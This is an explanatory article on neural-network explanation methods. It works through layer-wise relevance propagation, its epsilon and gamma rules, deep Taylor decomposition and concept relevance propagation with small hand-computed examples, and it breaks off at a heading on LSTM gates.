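# In-hoc explanation of neural networks: layer-wise relevance propagation, concept activation vectors and what they require of a model

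## What in-hoc explanation means

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) tries to give people reasons for a machine-learning model's predictions. The need is greatest for neural networks, which can be very accurate but work through thousands to billions of numbers that no one can read as reasons. Some explanation methods study only how a network's answers change when its inputs change. Others examine the network's internal workings. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a prediction's score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. Concept activation vectors (CAVs) represent a human idea, such as "striped", as a direction among the network's internal values. Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023), in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, call methods that examine a network's internal workings "in-hoc". Their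 viewpoint paper is a call to action rather than an experiment, and the journal version appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

Suppose a university uses a small neural network to predict whether a student will pass an online course. The network takes three inputs: her quiz average (0.8), the share of videos she watched (0.5) and the share of deadlines she missed (0.4). It has one middle layer with two units, A and B. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights and adds up the products. Unit A has weights of 2, 1 and −1, so its value is 1.6 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.7. Unit B has weights of −1, 0 and 3, so its value is −0.8 + 0 + 1.2 = 0.4.

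Each unit then applies an activation function to its sum. A common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the unit's activation, and a layer's activations together form a vector, here (1.7, 0.4). The output unit has weights of 1 and −2 for A and B, which gives 1.7 − 0.8 = 0.9. This is the logit, the network's score for "pass" before it becomes a probability. The logistic function then converts 0.9 into a probability of 0.71. Real networks also add a constant called a bias to each sum and have far more units and layers, but the arithmetic is similar.

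During training, an algorithm runs the network on records of past students and adjusts the weights little by little until the predictions fit what happened. After that the weights stay fixed, and running the network on a new student is called inference.

A gradient measures how fast one number in the network changes when others change. For this student, the gradient of the logit with respect to the three inputs is (4, 1, −7). Raising her quiz average by 0.01 would raise the logit by 0.04, partly because unit A would grow and partly because unit B, which lowers the logit, would shrink. The gradient with respect to the middle layer is (1, −2). Software computes both gradients by working backwards from the output, a procedure called backpropagation.

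A gradient holds only near the input at which the software computes it. If the same student had missed no deadlines, unit B's sum would be −0.8, so ReLU would set the unit's activation to zero and the gradient would become (2, 1, −1). The same network would then be one-seventh as sensitive to missed deadlines.

Someone with black-box access to a model can only send in records and receive outputs such as 0.71. White-box access also lets them read the model's weights, activations and gradients.

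### The three stages

Swamy and colleagues sort explanations by the stage of the modelling process at which they enter.

An explanation is *intrinsic* when the model's own structure shows the path to its decision. In a decision tree, for example, a reader can follow the questions from the top of the tree to the answer.

*In-hoc* explanation means interpreting a model's gradients at inference, or customising its training so that the model yields extra information. Grad-CAM, for example, uses backpropagation to highlight the regions of an image that mattered for a prediction.

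*Post-hoc* explanation fits a separate explainer to a black-box model after the model has made its decision. Two widely used examples are LIME and SHAP, programs that need only the model's inputs and outputs.

The paper mentions LRP and concept activation vectors in a single sentence, which describes them as in-hoc methods that have shown success in predicting student success and identifying skin conditions but "require specific model architectures or access to model weights". As evidence, it cites one study per field, and the education study is not the one it cites for LRP.

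The in-hoc definition covers both reading a model's gradients, which leaves the model unchanged, and customising its training, which produces a different model. The gradient part doesn't fit LRP exactly, since LRP sends scores backwards by its own rules and not simply as gradients. Swamy's doctoral thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), has a looser wording that fits better, in which an in-hoc explainer interprets "the model weights at inference time". The thesis also classes concept bottleneck models as intrinsic. These networks must first predict human-chosen concepts and then base their answer on them. They too depend on a special design and special training, so the border between intrinsic and in-hoc is not sharp.

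### Why others call the same methods post-hoc

The people who develop and apply these methods mostly use other terms. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing*, which Swamy and colleagues cite for LRP, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020) divide the field into ante-hoc methods, which train a model that explains itself, and post-hoc methods, which explain a model that does not. They class LRP as post-hoc. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced concept activation vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, along with TCAV, a way of testing a network with them. They also describe two options, using an inherently interpretable model or "post-processing" an existing one, and choose the second. One of their stated goals was a method that works without retraining or modifying the network. The developers of concept relevance propagation, a later extension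 of LRP, also call their method post-hoc.

Grad-CAM is also a poor example of a separate class, since *Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI* (2023) and *Walking the Web of Concept-Class Relationships in Incrementally Trained Interpretable Models* (2025) both classify the paper that introduced it as post-hoc work.

The labels are confusing partly because they refer both to when someone makes the explanation and to whether making it requires looking inside the model.

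Papers differ on what an explanation must come after to count as post-hoc. In *Categorical Foundations of Explainable AI*, a post-hoc method extracts explanations from a model that has finished training. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of interpretability for language models, it produces its explanation after the prediction. LRP is post-hoc under both definitions, because it cannot start until the network has produced the score that it divides up. TCAV is post-hoc under the first, but the second hardly applies because TCAV's result summarises a whole class of inputs. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) has a category for interpretation *during* inference, but reserves it for models that produce human-readable values in the course of computing their output. Relevance scores don't meet this condition, because the network reaches its answer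 whether or not anyone computes them.

The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) divides post-hoc methods by the level of a model they access, behavioural or internal. LIME and SHAP work at the behavioural level, perturbing inputs and observing the outputs, while other methods examine a model's intermediate representations. Swamy and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, but they use it to separate post-hoc from in-hoc methods.

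| Method | Does it use the model's internals? | When does the explanation arise? | Label in Swamy and colleagues | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | The model's rules are the explanation | With the model itself | Intrinsic | Intrinsic or ante-hoc |
| Training changed to yield extra information | Yes | The groundwork comes during training | In-hoc | Ante-hoc |
| LRP, Grad-CAM | Yes | After training, once a prediction exists | In-hoc | Post-hoc |
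| CAVs and TCAV | Yes | After training | In-hoc | Post-hoc |
| LIME, SHAP | No | After training, by querying the model | Post-hoc | Post-hoc |

Like Swamy and colleagues, Sokol and Vogt (2023) reserve "post-hoc" for methods that construct a separate explanatory model, though they also find the distinction between ante-hoc and post-hoc vague. But usage is loose. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes post-hoc explanation as passing a model's outcome through an additional surrogate model, yet its list of common techniques includes derivative-based methods, which need no surrogate. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) says that the terminology is not standardised.

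The term "in-hoc" is therefore misleading about when LRP and concept activation vectors are applied, but it is useful for describing the access they need. It separates methods that anyone can run on a black-box model from methods that need the cooperation of the model's owner, a distinction that the broad sense of "post-hoc" doesn't make.

### Other uses of the word

"In-hoc" seems to be rare outside the work of Swamy and her co-authors, and it has no settled meaning. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025) use it differently in the title of *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*. They add a term to the training objective that rewards a network for aligning its activations with concept vectors, such as one for the tiny bulges in blood vessels that mark early diabetic eye disease. They do this to make the network more robust, not to explain it,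 and they describe the concept vectors themselves as post-hoc. On five sets of eye images from other sources, the average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes) rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, while accuracy on images like those in training fell from 96.8% to 94.7%.

This comes close to the second half of the viewpoint's definition, which covers customised training, but other terms are also used for that. In *Pre Hoc and Co Hoc Explainability*, Acun and Nasraoui (2025) use those two labels for frameworks that build interpretability into training.

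Recent overviews use only two categories. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, divides methods into ante-hoc and post-hoc. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) separates interpretable models from all other methods, so it groups LIME and SHAP with concept-based methods and the analysis of a network's internal computations. The methods are common even though the term "in-hoc" is rare. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and 31% dealt with concept-based explanations, more than with any other topic.

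### Five needs, and the case against LIME and SHAP

The viewpoint's main target is post-hoc explanation in the narrow sense. Swamy and colleagues are concerned with "human-centric" uses, where a person such as a teacher or doctor relies directly on a prediction to make a decision, and they set five requirements for explanations there:

- **Real-time:** the explanation arrives within seconds, not tens of minutes.
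- **Accurate:** it reflects how the network reached its decision, or at least comes with a level of confidence.
- **Actionable:** it helps someone choose an appropriate action or intervention.
- **Human-interpretable:** people other than computer scientists can understand it.
- **Consistent:** similar cases get similar explanations, and the explanations do not swing wildly over a series of predictions.

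LIME makes many altered copies of the student's record, runs them through the network, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of that simple model are the explanation. If LIME fits the logit and alters the record only slightly, the coefficients are roughly 4, 1 and −7, the same as the gradient. If it alters the record more, some copies switch unit B off, and the coefficients for quizzes and deadlines move towards 2 and −1. The explanation therefore depends partly on how much LIME is set to alter the record.

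SHAP, which is based on game theory, compares the student with reference data. It credits each input with its average effect on the score across every order in which the reference values could be replaced with hers. Suppose, for simplicity, that the reference is a single student with a quiz average of 0.6, half the videos watched and a fifth of the deadlines missed, whose logit is 1.5. SHAP then credits the quizzes with +0.6, the deadlines with −1.2 and the videos with 0, which add up to −0.6, the difference between her logit of 0.9 and the reference student's 1.5. LIME gives the videos a coefficient of 1. Both results are correct. LIME estimates what would happen if she watched more, while SHAP accounts for how she differs from the reference student, and both watched the same share of the videos. A teacher who sees only two rankings of "important features" can't tell that they measure different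 things.

Explainers disagree widely on real models. In her thesis, Swamy ran five explainers on prediction models for five online courses: LIME, two versions of SHAP, and DiCE and CEM, which look for changes or contrasts that bear on the outcome. The explainers disagreed systematically about which features mattered for the same students and models. They were also slow, often taking ten minutes per student in courses with hundreds or thousands of students. She then interviewed 26 university educators, who did not agree on which explanations to trust, although over 75% found something in the explanations that they could act on in designing their next course. This complicates the argument a little, since educators can apparently act on explanations that aren't reliable.

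Swamy and colleagues add that post-hoc explanations rarely come with a measure of confidence and are hard to check. Experts can't settle whether an explanation is correct, because people tend to prefer explanations that match what they already believed, and a plausible explanation may still misdescribe the model. A better check is to remove the features that an explanation identifies as important and measure how much the prediction changes, but this takes time and doesn't account for dependencies between features.

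Swamy and colleagues do not assess LRP or concept activation vectors against the same five needs. Their stated objection to in-hoc methods concerns only architecture and access. Speed is probably not a problem, since a backward pass takes about as long as a prediction. Accuracy is less certain, because an explanation read from a network's internals can still be wrong. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises a version of this concern about gradient methods and probes (small classifiers trained on a network's activations, much like those behind concept activation vectors). It argues that such methods can succeed in principle, but that ordinary training optimises a network only for prediction, so nothing guarantees that its internal variables will support an explanation.

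The viewpoint therefore recommends neural networks that are interpretable by design rather than in-hoc explanation, and it proposes two ideas. InterpretCC selects a small set of features, or groups of features, for each input and lets the rest of the network use only those, so the selection is itself the explanation. The selection shows which features the network used, but not how it combined them. I2MD compares snapshots of a model during training to show which skills it learns when. Taken literally, the viewpoint's own definition makes I2MD look closer to in-hoc than to intrinsic explanation.

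Whether such designs can replace explanation after training is an open question. Moshkovitz and colleagues also prefer interpretable models where feasible, but point out that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable-by-design form. Post-hoc methods in the broad sense, including those Swamy and colleagues call in-hoc, are often the only tools available for these models.

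## How layer-wise relevance propagation works

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP to divide an image classifier's score among the pixels. LRP estimates how much of the existing score each pixel accounts for, so the pixels' shares should add up to the score. A gradient instead measures how the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter.

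### The backward pass

A network with two inputs is enough to show the whole procedure. The inputs are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and the hidden units are h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂). The output is h₁ − h₂, and there are no biases.

LRP first runs the network on the input in an ordinary forward pass and stores every activation. Here h₁ = 3, h₂ = 1 and the output is 2.

The user then chooses one output score to explain. A network that recognises the ten digits has ten scores, and each has its own explanation. Bach and colleagues trained such a network to 98.25% accuracy on handwritten digits and explained its scores for an image of a 2. The lower part of the digit had strongly positive relevance for both the class "2" and the class "6". The score for "6" was negative because the upper arc, which a 6 doesn't have, had strongly negative relevance. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional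 and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, points out that when a network gives a wrong answer, it can be useful to start from the score of the correct class.

The score that LRP distributes is normally the logit, not the probability. A logit of zero means the evidence for and against the class is balanced, but the logistic function converts it to a probability of 0.5. If LRP started from the probability, it would distribute 0.5 among inputs that together favored neither side.

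The output unit's relevance is its score, here 2. From there LRP works backwards, and each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed to its sum. If unit i has activation aᵢ, and the weight from i to unit j is wᵢⱼ, then i contributes aᵢwᵢⱼ to j's sum, zⱼ. The basic rule, also called LRP-0, gives i this part of j's relevance Rⱼ:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

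In the example, h₁ contributed 3 to the output and h₂ contributed −1, for a sum of 2. The output's relevance is also 2, so h₁ receives 3/2 of it, or 3, and h₂ receives −1/2 of it, or −1. Relevance passes through the ReLU step unchanged, so that step needs no rule of its own.

One layer further down, x₁ contributed 1 and x₂ contributed 2 to h₁'s sum of 3, so they receive 1 and 2 of its relevance. For h₂ the contributions were 2 and −1, and the sum was 1. Since h₂ has a relevance of −1, x₁ receives −2 and x₂ receives +1. An input that reduced h₂ ends up with positive relevance, because h₂ itself reduced the output. Each input's relevance is the sum of what it receives:

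| Input | From h₁ | From h₂ | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| x₂ | 2 | 1 | 3 |

For an image, a heatmap shows each pixel's relevance as a colour, often red for positive values and blue for negative ones. Each pixel in a colour image has three input values, so their relevances are usually added together first.

LRP needs white-box access because its backward pass uses the weights of every layer and the activations stored in the forward pass. According to Samek and colleagues, implementations on graphics processors produce hundreds of explanations per second.

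### Conservation

In the example the relevances sum to 2 at every layer: 2 at the output, 3 − 1 in the middle and −1 + 3 at the inputs. This equality across layers is called conservation. Bach and colleagues derive it from two conditions. A unit's relevance must equal the sum of what it receives from above, and the unit must pass on exactly that amount. They define LRP as any procedure that meets these conditions, so the basic rule is only one version of LRP.

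The conditions are weak, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual relevances are right. Bach and colleagues construct a formula that satisfies conservation but gives every input's relevance the same sign as the prediction, so no input can count against the class. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two simpler examples. Conservation also holds if the score is divided equally among all the pixels or assigned entirely to the first one.

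Most real networks have biases, so conservation holds only approximately. If h₁ had a bias of 1, its sum would be 4. The inputs would have contributed only 3 of the 4, so they would receive three-quarters of h₁'s relevance and the bias would absorb the rest. If the bias were −1, the sum would be 2, and the inputs would receive one and a half times h₁'s relevance. In general, the inputs of unit j receive 1 − bⱼ/zⱼ times its relevance, where bⱼ is the bias.

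Software can restore the total by dividing the bias's share among the inputs or by leaving biases out of the denominators. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) gives the second as a condition for exact conservation. Either way, the inputs get credit for a part of the score that the network would have added regardless of their values.

### The epsilon and gamma rules

The basic rule divides by zⱼ, which causes trouble when large contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 100 and −99.9 to a unit, the sum is 0.1, and the inputs receive 1,000 and −999 times the unit's relevance. Bach and colleagues therefore proposed the epsilon rule, which adds a small positive number ε, the stabiliser, to the denominator:

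Rᵢ←ⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) · Rⱼ

When zⱼ is negative, the rule subtracts ε instead, so that the denominator always moves away from zero. The stabiliser absorbs some relevance at every unit, and a larger fraction where the sum is small. With ε = 1, a value chosen here to make the effect visible, h₁ passes on three-quarters of its relevance and h₂ passes on half. The inputs receive −0.17 and 1.33, a total of 1.17 instead of 2.

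How much this matters depends on the size of ε. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses 0.001, which is little more than a numerical safeguard. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses 0.1, which it describes as relatively large, enough to damp units with small sums and smooth the result. At such values the rule also acts as a filter, and the loss of relevance is deliberate. If ε were very large, no relevance would reach the inputs.

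The gamma rule, from the chapter *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), by Montavon, Binder and colleagues, deals with a different problem. In deep image networks, positive and negative relevance often alternate from pixel to pixel in a way that no one can interpret. The gamma rule favours positive contributions by increasing the positive weights:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = aᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₕ aₕ(wₕⱼ + γwₕⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

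Here w⁺ equals the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the sum in the denominator runs over all units h that feed j. With γ = 0 this is the basic rule. With γ = 1 every positive weight counts double. At the output, h₁'s contribution rises from 3 to 6 while h₂'s stays at −1, so the sum is 5. h₁ then receives 6/5 of 2, or 2.4, and h₂ receives −0.4. The inputs of h₁ still share its relevance in the ratio 1 to 2, so they receive 0.8 and 1.6. For h₂ the contributions become 4 and −1, with a sum of 3, so x₁ receives 4/3 of −0.4 and x₂ receives −1/3 of −0.4. The totals are about 0.27 for x₁ and 1.73 for x₂.

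These also sum to 2, but x₁ now has positive relevance, whereas the basic rule gave it −1. The sign changes at γ = 0.5. The network and input are the same, so the explanation depends on the choice of rule, and a published heatmap is incomplete without its rule and settings.

Neither sign is the only correct one, because "the contribution of x₁" has no single meaning in a network with ReLU units, and each rule in effect defines it differently. Raising x₁ slightly lowers the output, which agrees with the basic rule. A relevance of −1 might also suggest that setting x₁ to zero would raise the output to 3, but the output stays at 2 because h₂ switches off and h₁ falls to 2. By that measure, x₁ made no difference.

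The simple form of the gamma rule assumes that activations and inputs are not negative. If an input is negative, a positive weight produces a negative contribution, and the rule amplifies that contribution instead of a positive one. This matters outside image recognition because analysts often rescale tabular data so that below-average values are negative. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) gives a generalised version that handles both signs.

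Bach and colleagues had also proposed the alpha-beta rule, which divides relevance among positive and negative contributions separately and weights the two groups by α and β. If only the positive contributions count, this becomes the z⁺-rule, which the gamma rule approaches as γ grows. According to *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, an image classifier, but α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

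| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Total | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | −1 | 3 | 2 | Divides relevance in exact proportion to contributions |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | −0.17 | 1.33 | 1.17 | Avoids division by sums near zero and damps weak units |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 0.27 | 1.73 | 2 | Favours positive contributions to reduce noise |
| z⁺ | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 | Ignores negative contributions |

Practitioners usually combine rules. Samek and colleagues suggest using the basic rule only at the very top of a network, the epsilon rule in the layers near the output, and the gamma or alpha-beta rule in the layers that process the image. Gates, attention and normalisation need their own rules.

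### Gradient times input

In the example, the gradient of the output with respect to x₁ is 1 − 2 = −1, and with respect to x₂ it is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Multiplying these by the inputs, 1 and 2, gives −1 and 3, the same relevances as the basic rule. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved in *Not Just A Black Box* that this match is not specific to this example.

The proof follows relevance along one path. When h₁ divides its relevance, the basic rule puts h₁'s sum in the denominator. But h₁'s relevance also has h₁'s activation as a factor, because h₁ received it in proportion to its contribution. For an active ReLU unit, the activation and the sum are equal, so they cancel, as they do at every hidden unit on the path. At the output, the score that LRP starts with cancels the last denominator. This leaves the input multiplied by the weights along the path. The path from x₁ through h₁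 gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and the path through h₂ gives 1 × 2 × (−1) = −2. Backpropagation also computes the gradient by adding up the products of weights over all active paths. An inactive ReLU unit has zero activation, so it receives no relevance, and the gradient through it is also zero.

The equality requires piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU, and denominators that include the biases. It doesn't apply to the digit network that Bach and colleagues trained, because its hidden units used the hyperbolic tangent, which is curved. The activation of such a unit differs from the sum, so the two don't cancel.

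For ReLU networks, though, the result makes it unclear what LRP adds, since anyone with access to the gradient can multiply it by the input without special rules for each layer. The product also implicitly compares the input with an input of zero. For the student in the earlier example, whose logit was 0.9, the basic rule assigns a relevance of 3.2 to her quiz average, 0.5 to her videos and −2.8 to her missed deadlines. SHAP assigned only 0.6 to the quizzes, because its reference student had a quiz average above zero.

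Shrikumar and colleagues also objected that a ReLU unit has no gradient when it is switched off, even though the fact that it is off may be informative. Their own method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. They trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain both the patterns GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they show, DeepLIFT highlights both patterns, whereas gradient times input misses GATA. This is weak evidence because it is a single sequence chosen by DeepLIFT's developers, but their argument about inactive units doesn't depend on it.

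Defenders of LRP accept the equality and reply that nobody should use the basic rule throughout a deep network. Gradients in such networks are noisy and can differ greatly between nearly identical images, a problem called gradient shattering. Samek and colleagues agree that the basic rule inherits this noise, and they recommend it only for simple functions. The epsilon rule is a partial remedy at best. *ECQx* (2021) describes the rule's results in ReLU networks as similar to gradient times input, with the noise suppressed only if ε is large enough.

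The gamma rule departs further from the gradient. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* reports that larger values of γ, especially in the lower layers, give explanations that are more robust and closer to Shapley values, the game-theoretic credits on which SHAP is based. This is an empirical observation and doesn't hold for every network. In the two-input example, with zero as the reference, the Shapley values are −0.5 and 2.5. The basic rule gives −1 and 3, which are closer to the Shapley values than the gamma rule's 0.27 and 1.73 with γ = 1.

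The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) interprets the gamma rule as a smoothed form of backpropagation, or as a gradient biased towards positive values. Other methods smooth the gradient by averaging it over many altered copies of the input, but LRP needs only one backward pass. On this reading, LRP deliberately distorts the gradient to make it easier to interpret.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that, under some rules, this distortion can assign relevance to an input that has no effect on the output. For example, let h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = x₁, and let the output again be h₁ − h₂. As long as neither input is negative, the output equals x₂, so x₁ has no effect. If both inputs are 1, the basic rule correctly gives x₁ a relevance of 0. The gamma rule with γ = 1 gives it a third of the total, because it amplifies the positive path through h₁ and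 the negative path through h₂ no longer fully cancels it. A less noisy heatmap can therefore be less accurate, and only tests on real networks can show which effect is larger.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely by intuition. Montavon and colleagues later derived such rules from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen reference point. The approximation is the function's value at that point plus, for each input, the slope there times the input's distance from the reference. If the function is zero at the reference point, then called a root point, only the input terms remain, and they can serve as relevances. For an image of a building, a good root point would be the same image with just the building blurred out.

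A single Taylor expansion of a whole network works badly. The search for a nearby root often ends at an image that looks the same to a person but changes the network's answer, so the difference between the two images doesn't explain the answer. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore makes a separate expansion for each unit. It treats the unit's relevance as a function of the activations in the layer below, picks a root point for that function and passes down the terms of the expansion as relevance, then repeats this for the next layer. The expansions are easy because an active ReLU unit is a linear function.

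Different root points produce different rules. Take h₂ = 2x₁ − 0.5x₂, which equals 1 at the input (1, 2), and suppose for simplicity that its relevance is also 1:

| Rule | Reference point | Distance from the input | x₁ receives | x₂ receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | (0, 0) | 2.24 | 2 | −1 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | (0.5, 1) | 1.12 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (0.33, 1.33) | 0.94 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
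| z⁺ | (0.5, 2) | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| w² | (0.53, 2.12) | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The basic rule compares the input with zero. Samek and colleagues attribute the rule's noise to the distance between the two, which brings irrelevant factors into the comparison. The z⁺-rule, which suits inputs that cannot be negative, changes only x₁, the input with a positive weight, until the unit's sum reaches zero. The w²-rule, which suits inputs that can take any value, divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights and uses the nearest root. The epsilon rule's reference point is not a root, since h₂ equals 0.5 there. The stabiliser absorbs this 0.5 of relevance.

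Montavon and colleagues tested the theory on a network with one hidden layer. Each image showed two handwritten digits side by side, and the network had to output 100 if one of them was between 0 and 3. The w²-rule and a variant of the z⁺-rule for pixel values conserved relevance and never made it negative, as the theory predicts. Most of the relevance fell on the digit the network had to detect. A single Taylor expansion of the whole network lost a large part of the relevance.

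The proofs behind these results cover only networks with one hidden layer, biases of zero or less, and an output that adds up the hidden units, so that no hidden unit can lower the class score. Even the two-input example isn't covered, because its output subtracts h₂.

For deeper networks, the theory relies on the approximation that a unit's relevance equals its activation times a constant. Samek and colleagues argue that this factor should vary little because it depends on the activations only through sums over many units, but their argument is not a proof. In the two-input example, the approximation is exact under the basic rule, where h₂'s relevance is always −1 times its activation as long as both hidden units are active. Under the gamma rule with γ = 1, the factor changes from −0.4 to −0.3 when x₁ rises from 1 to 1.5.

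The theory also has gaps for particular rules. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) notes that zero, the reference point of the basic rule, is not always a valid root point. For example, if a unit has a bias, its sum is not zero when its inputs are zero. The alpha-beta rule fits the theory only with α = 1 and β = 0, so the theory does not justify the setting that worked well on CaffeNet.

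Even where the theory applies, it allows more than one rule. It shows what comparison each rule makes, which helps in choosing one, but someone still has to choose the root point. The derivation also can't establish that the resulting heatmap matches what the network computes. Checking that requires experiments, such as deleting the inputs with the highest relevance or randomising the network's weights.

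### Concept relevance propagation

A heatmap shows where the relevant pixels are but not what the network detected there. If the pixels around a bird's eye are relevant, the network may have responded to their colour, their shape or both. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) extends LRP to separate these possibilities.

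Concept relevance propagation uses the structure of convolutional networks, a common design for images. A layer in such a network applies many small filters across the whole image, and the activations from one filter form a channel. A channel often responds to something people can recognise, such as fur. The method runs the usual backward pass, but at a chosen layer it keeps the relevance of the selected channels and sets that of the others to zero. The pass then continues as before, so the heatmap shows only the relevance that flowed through the selected channels.

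In the two-input example, if only h₁ can pass on relevance, x₁ receives 1 and x₂ receives 2. If only h₂ can, they receive −2 and 1. These two restricted explanations add up to the full one, which gives −1 to x₁ and 3 to x₂. They also show that the −1 for x₁ combines a positive effect through h₁ with a larger negative effect through h₂.

In one of Achtibat and colleagues' examples, a network classifies an image as a dog. The restricted heatmaps show separately where the channels for "fur" and "eye" matter, and summing each channel's relevance shows that fur mattered more, which is unclear from the ordinary heatmap. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap highlights the head most strongly. The restricted heatmaps attribute the head's relevance to channels for a red spot and for black eyes, but the most relevant feature is the dotted pattern on the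 bird's body. The red-spot channel is also relevant at a red stripe in the tail feathers.

Achtibat and colleagues name the channels themselves. To find out what a channel responds to, they collect the images in which it has the highest relevance for a class, crop them to the relevant part and look at what they have in common. They prefer this to the usual practice of collecting the images that activate the channel most, because a channel can be strongly active without affecting the prediction. They acknowledge that labels such as "red spot" rest on their subjective reading of the images.

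Separating the channels is especially useful for networks that outline objects, since an ordinary heatmap often looks much like the outline itself. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to these networks and to object detectors. In an image of a horse jumping a hurdle, a channel for vertical bars contributed to the detection of the horse, and its relevance lay on the hurdle. The network was partly relying on the horse's surroundings, so a hurdle without a horse could mislead it.

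Dreyer and colleagues treat every channel as a separate concept. The restricted heatmaps will therefore split a concept that the network spreads over several channels and mix concepts that share a channel. Dreyer and colleagues note that others represent a concept as a direction that combines many units, as concept activation vectors do, and that their own method could in principle follow such directions too.

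## What relevance propagation needs from each type of layer

Relevance propagation needs a rule for dividing relevance at every type of operation between the output and the input. Someone has to choose these rules, whereas calculus determines how backpropagation passes a gradient through any differentiable operation. The basic, epsilon and gamma rules cover only weighted sums. Modern networks also pool, normalise and multiply activations, so they need additional rules.

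Suppose a unit multiplies two activations, 2 and 3, and has a relevance of 6. Gradient times input assigns 6 to each activation, so the total doubles to 12. Blocking the backward pass at this unit loses all 6. Giving all 6 to the first activation preserves the total, but misdirects the relevance if the second activation decided the answer.

### Convolution, pooling and batch normalisation

Each filter in a convolutional layer computes a weighted sum over one small patch of the image at a time. The layer is therefore a linear layer in which most weights are zero, and the epsilon and gamma rules apply unchanged. A pixel usually belongs to several overlapping patches, and its relevance is the sum of what it receives from all of them.

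Pooling layers summarise each small region in one number. Average pooling is another weighted sum, with equal weights, so each activation receives relevance in proportion to its size. Max pooling keeps only the largest activation, and the usual rule gives that activation all the relevance. If a region contains 5, 4.9, 0 and 0, the 4.9 receives nothing, even though removing the 5 would only lower the output to 4.9. A user who wants both activations to receive relevance can apply the rule for average pooling instead, since both rules conserve the total.

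During training, batch normalisation rescales each unit's values using the mean and spread of a batch of examples. At inference it uses fixed values for both, so it only multiplies each unit's sum by one constant and adds another. Software can therefore merge it into the linear layer before it by multiplying that layer's weights and bias by the first constant, then adding the second to the bias. If batch normalisation comes after the activation function, software can usually merge it into the next linear layer instead. The merged network computes the same outputs with one fewer layer.

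Merging doesn't change the inputs' relevance under the basic rule, but it can under the gamma rule. Suppose a unit has two inputs of 1, with weights of 1 and −3, and batch normalisation multiplies their sum of −2 by −1. The merged layer has weights of −1 and 3. The basic rule gives the inputs −0.5 and 1.5 times the unit's relevance. With γ = 1, the gamma rule gives them −0.2 and 1.2 times the relevance in the merged layer, but −2 and 3 times in the unmerged layer. In the unmerged layer, the simple gamma rule doubles the weight of 1, which belongs to the input that lowers the final value, and so amplifies the cancellation it is supposed to dampen. The generalised gamma rule avoids this error because it takes the sign of the sum into account.

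### Skip connections

Many deep networks add a block's input x to its output F(x), so that information can bypass the block. Backpropagation sends the same gradient down both routes, but LRP has to divide the relevance between them, because copying it would double the total at every block. After the 16 blocks of ResNet-50, a common image network, the total would be 65,536 times too large.

The standard rule for a sum x + F(x) divides relevance between the two terms in proportion to their values. If x is 3 and F(x) is −1, they receive 3/2 and −1/2 of the relevance. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) describes a variant that uses absolute values, which would give 3/4 and 1/4. Both rules conserve relevance, but the variant drops the minus sign, which showed that F(x) partly cancelled x. The standard rule, like the basic rule, is unstable when the two terms nearly cancel.

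### Gates in an LSTM

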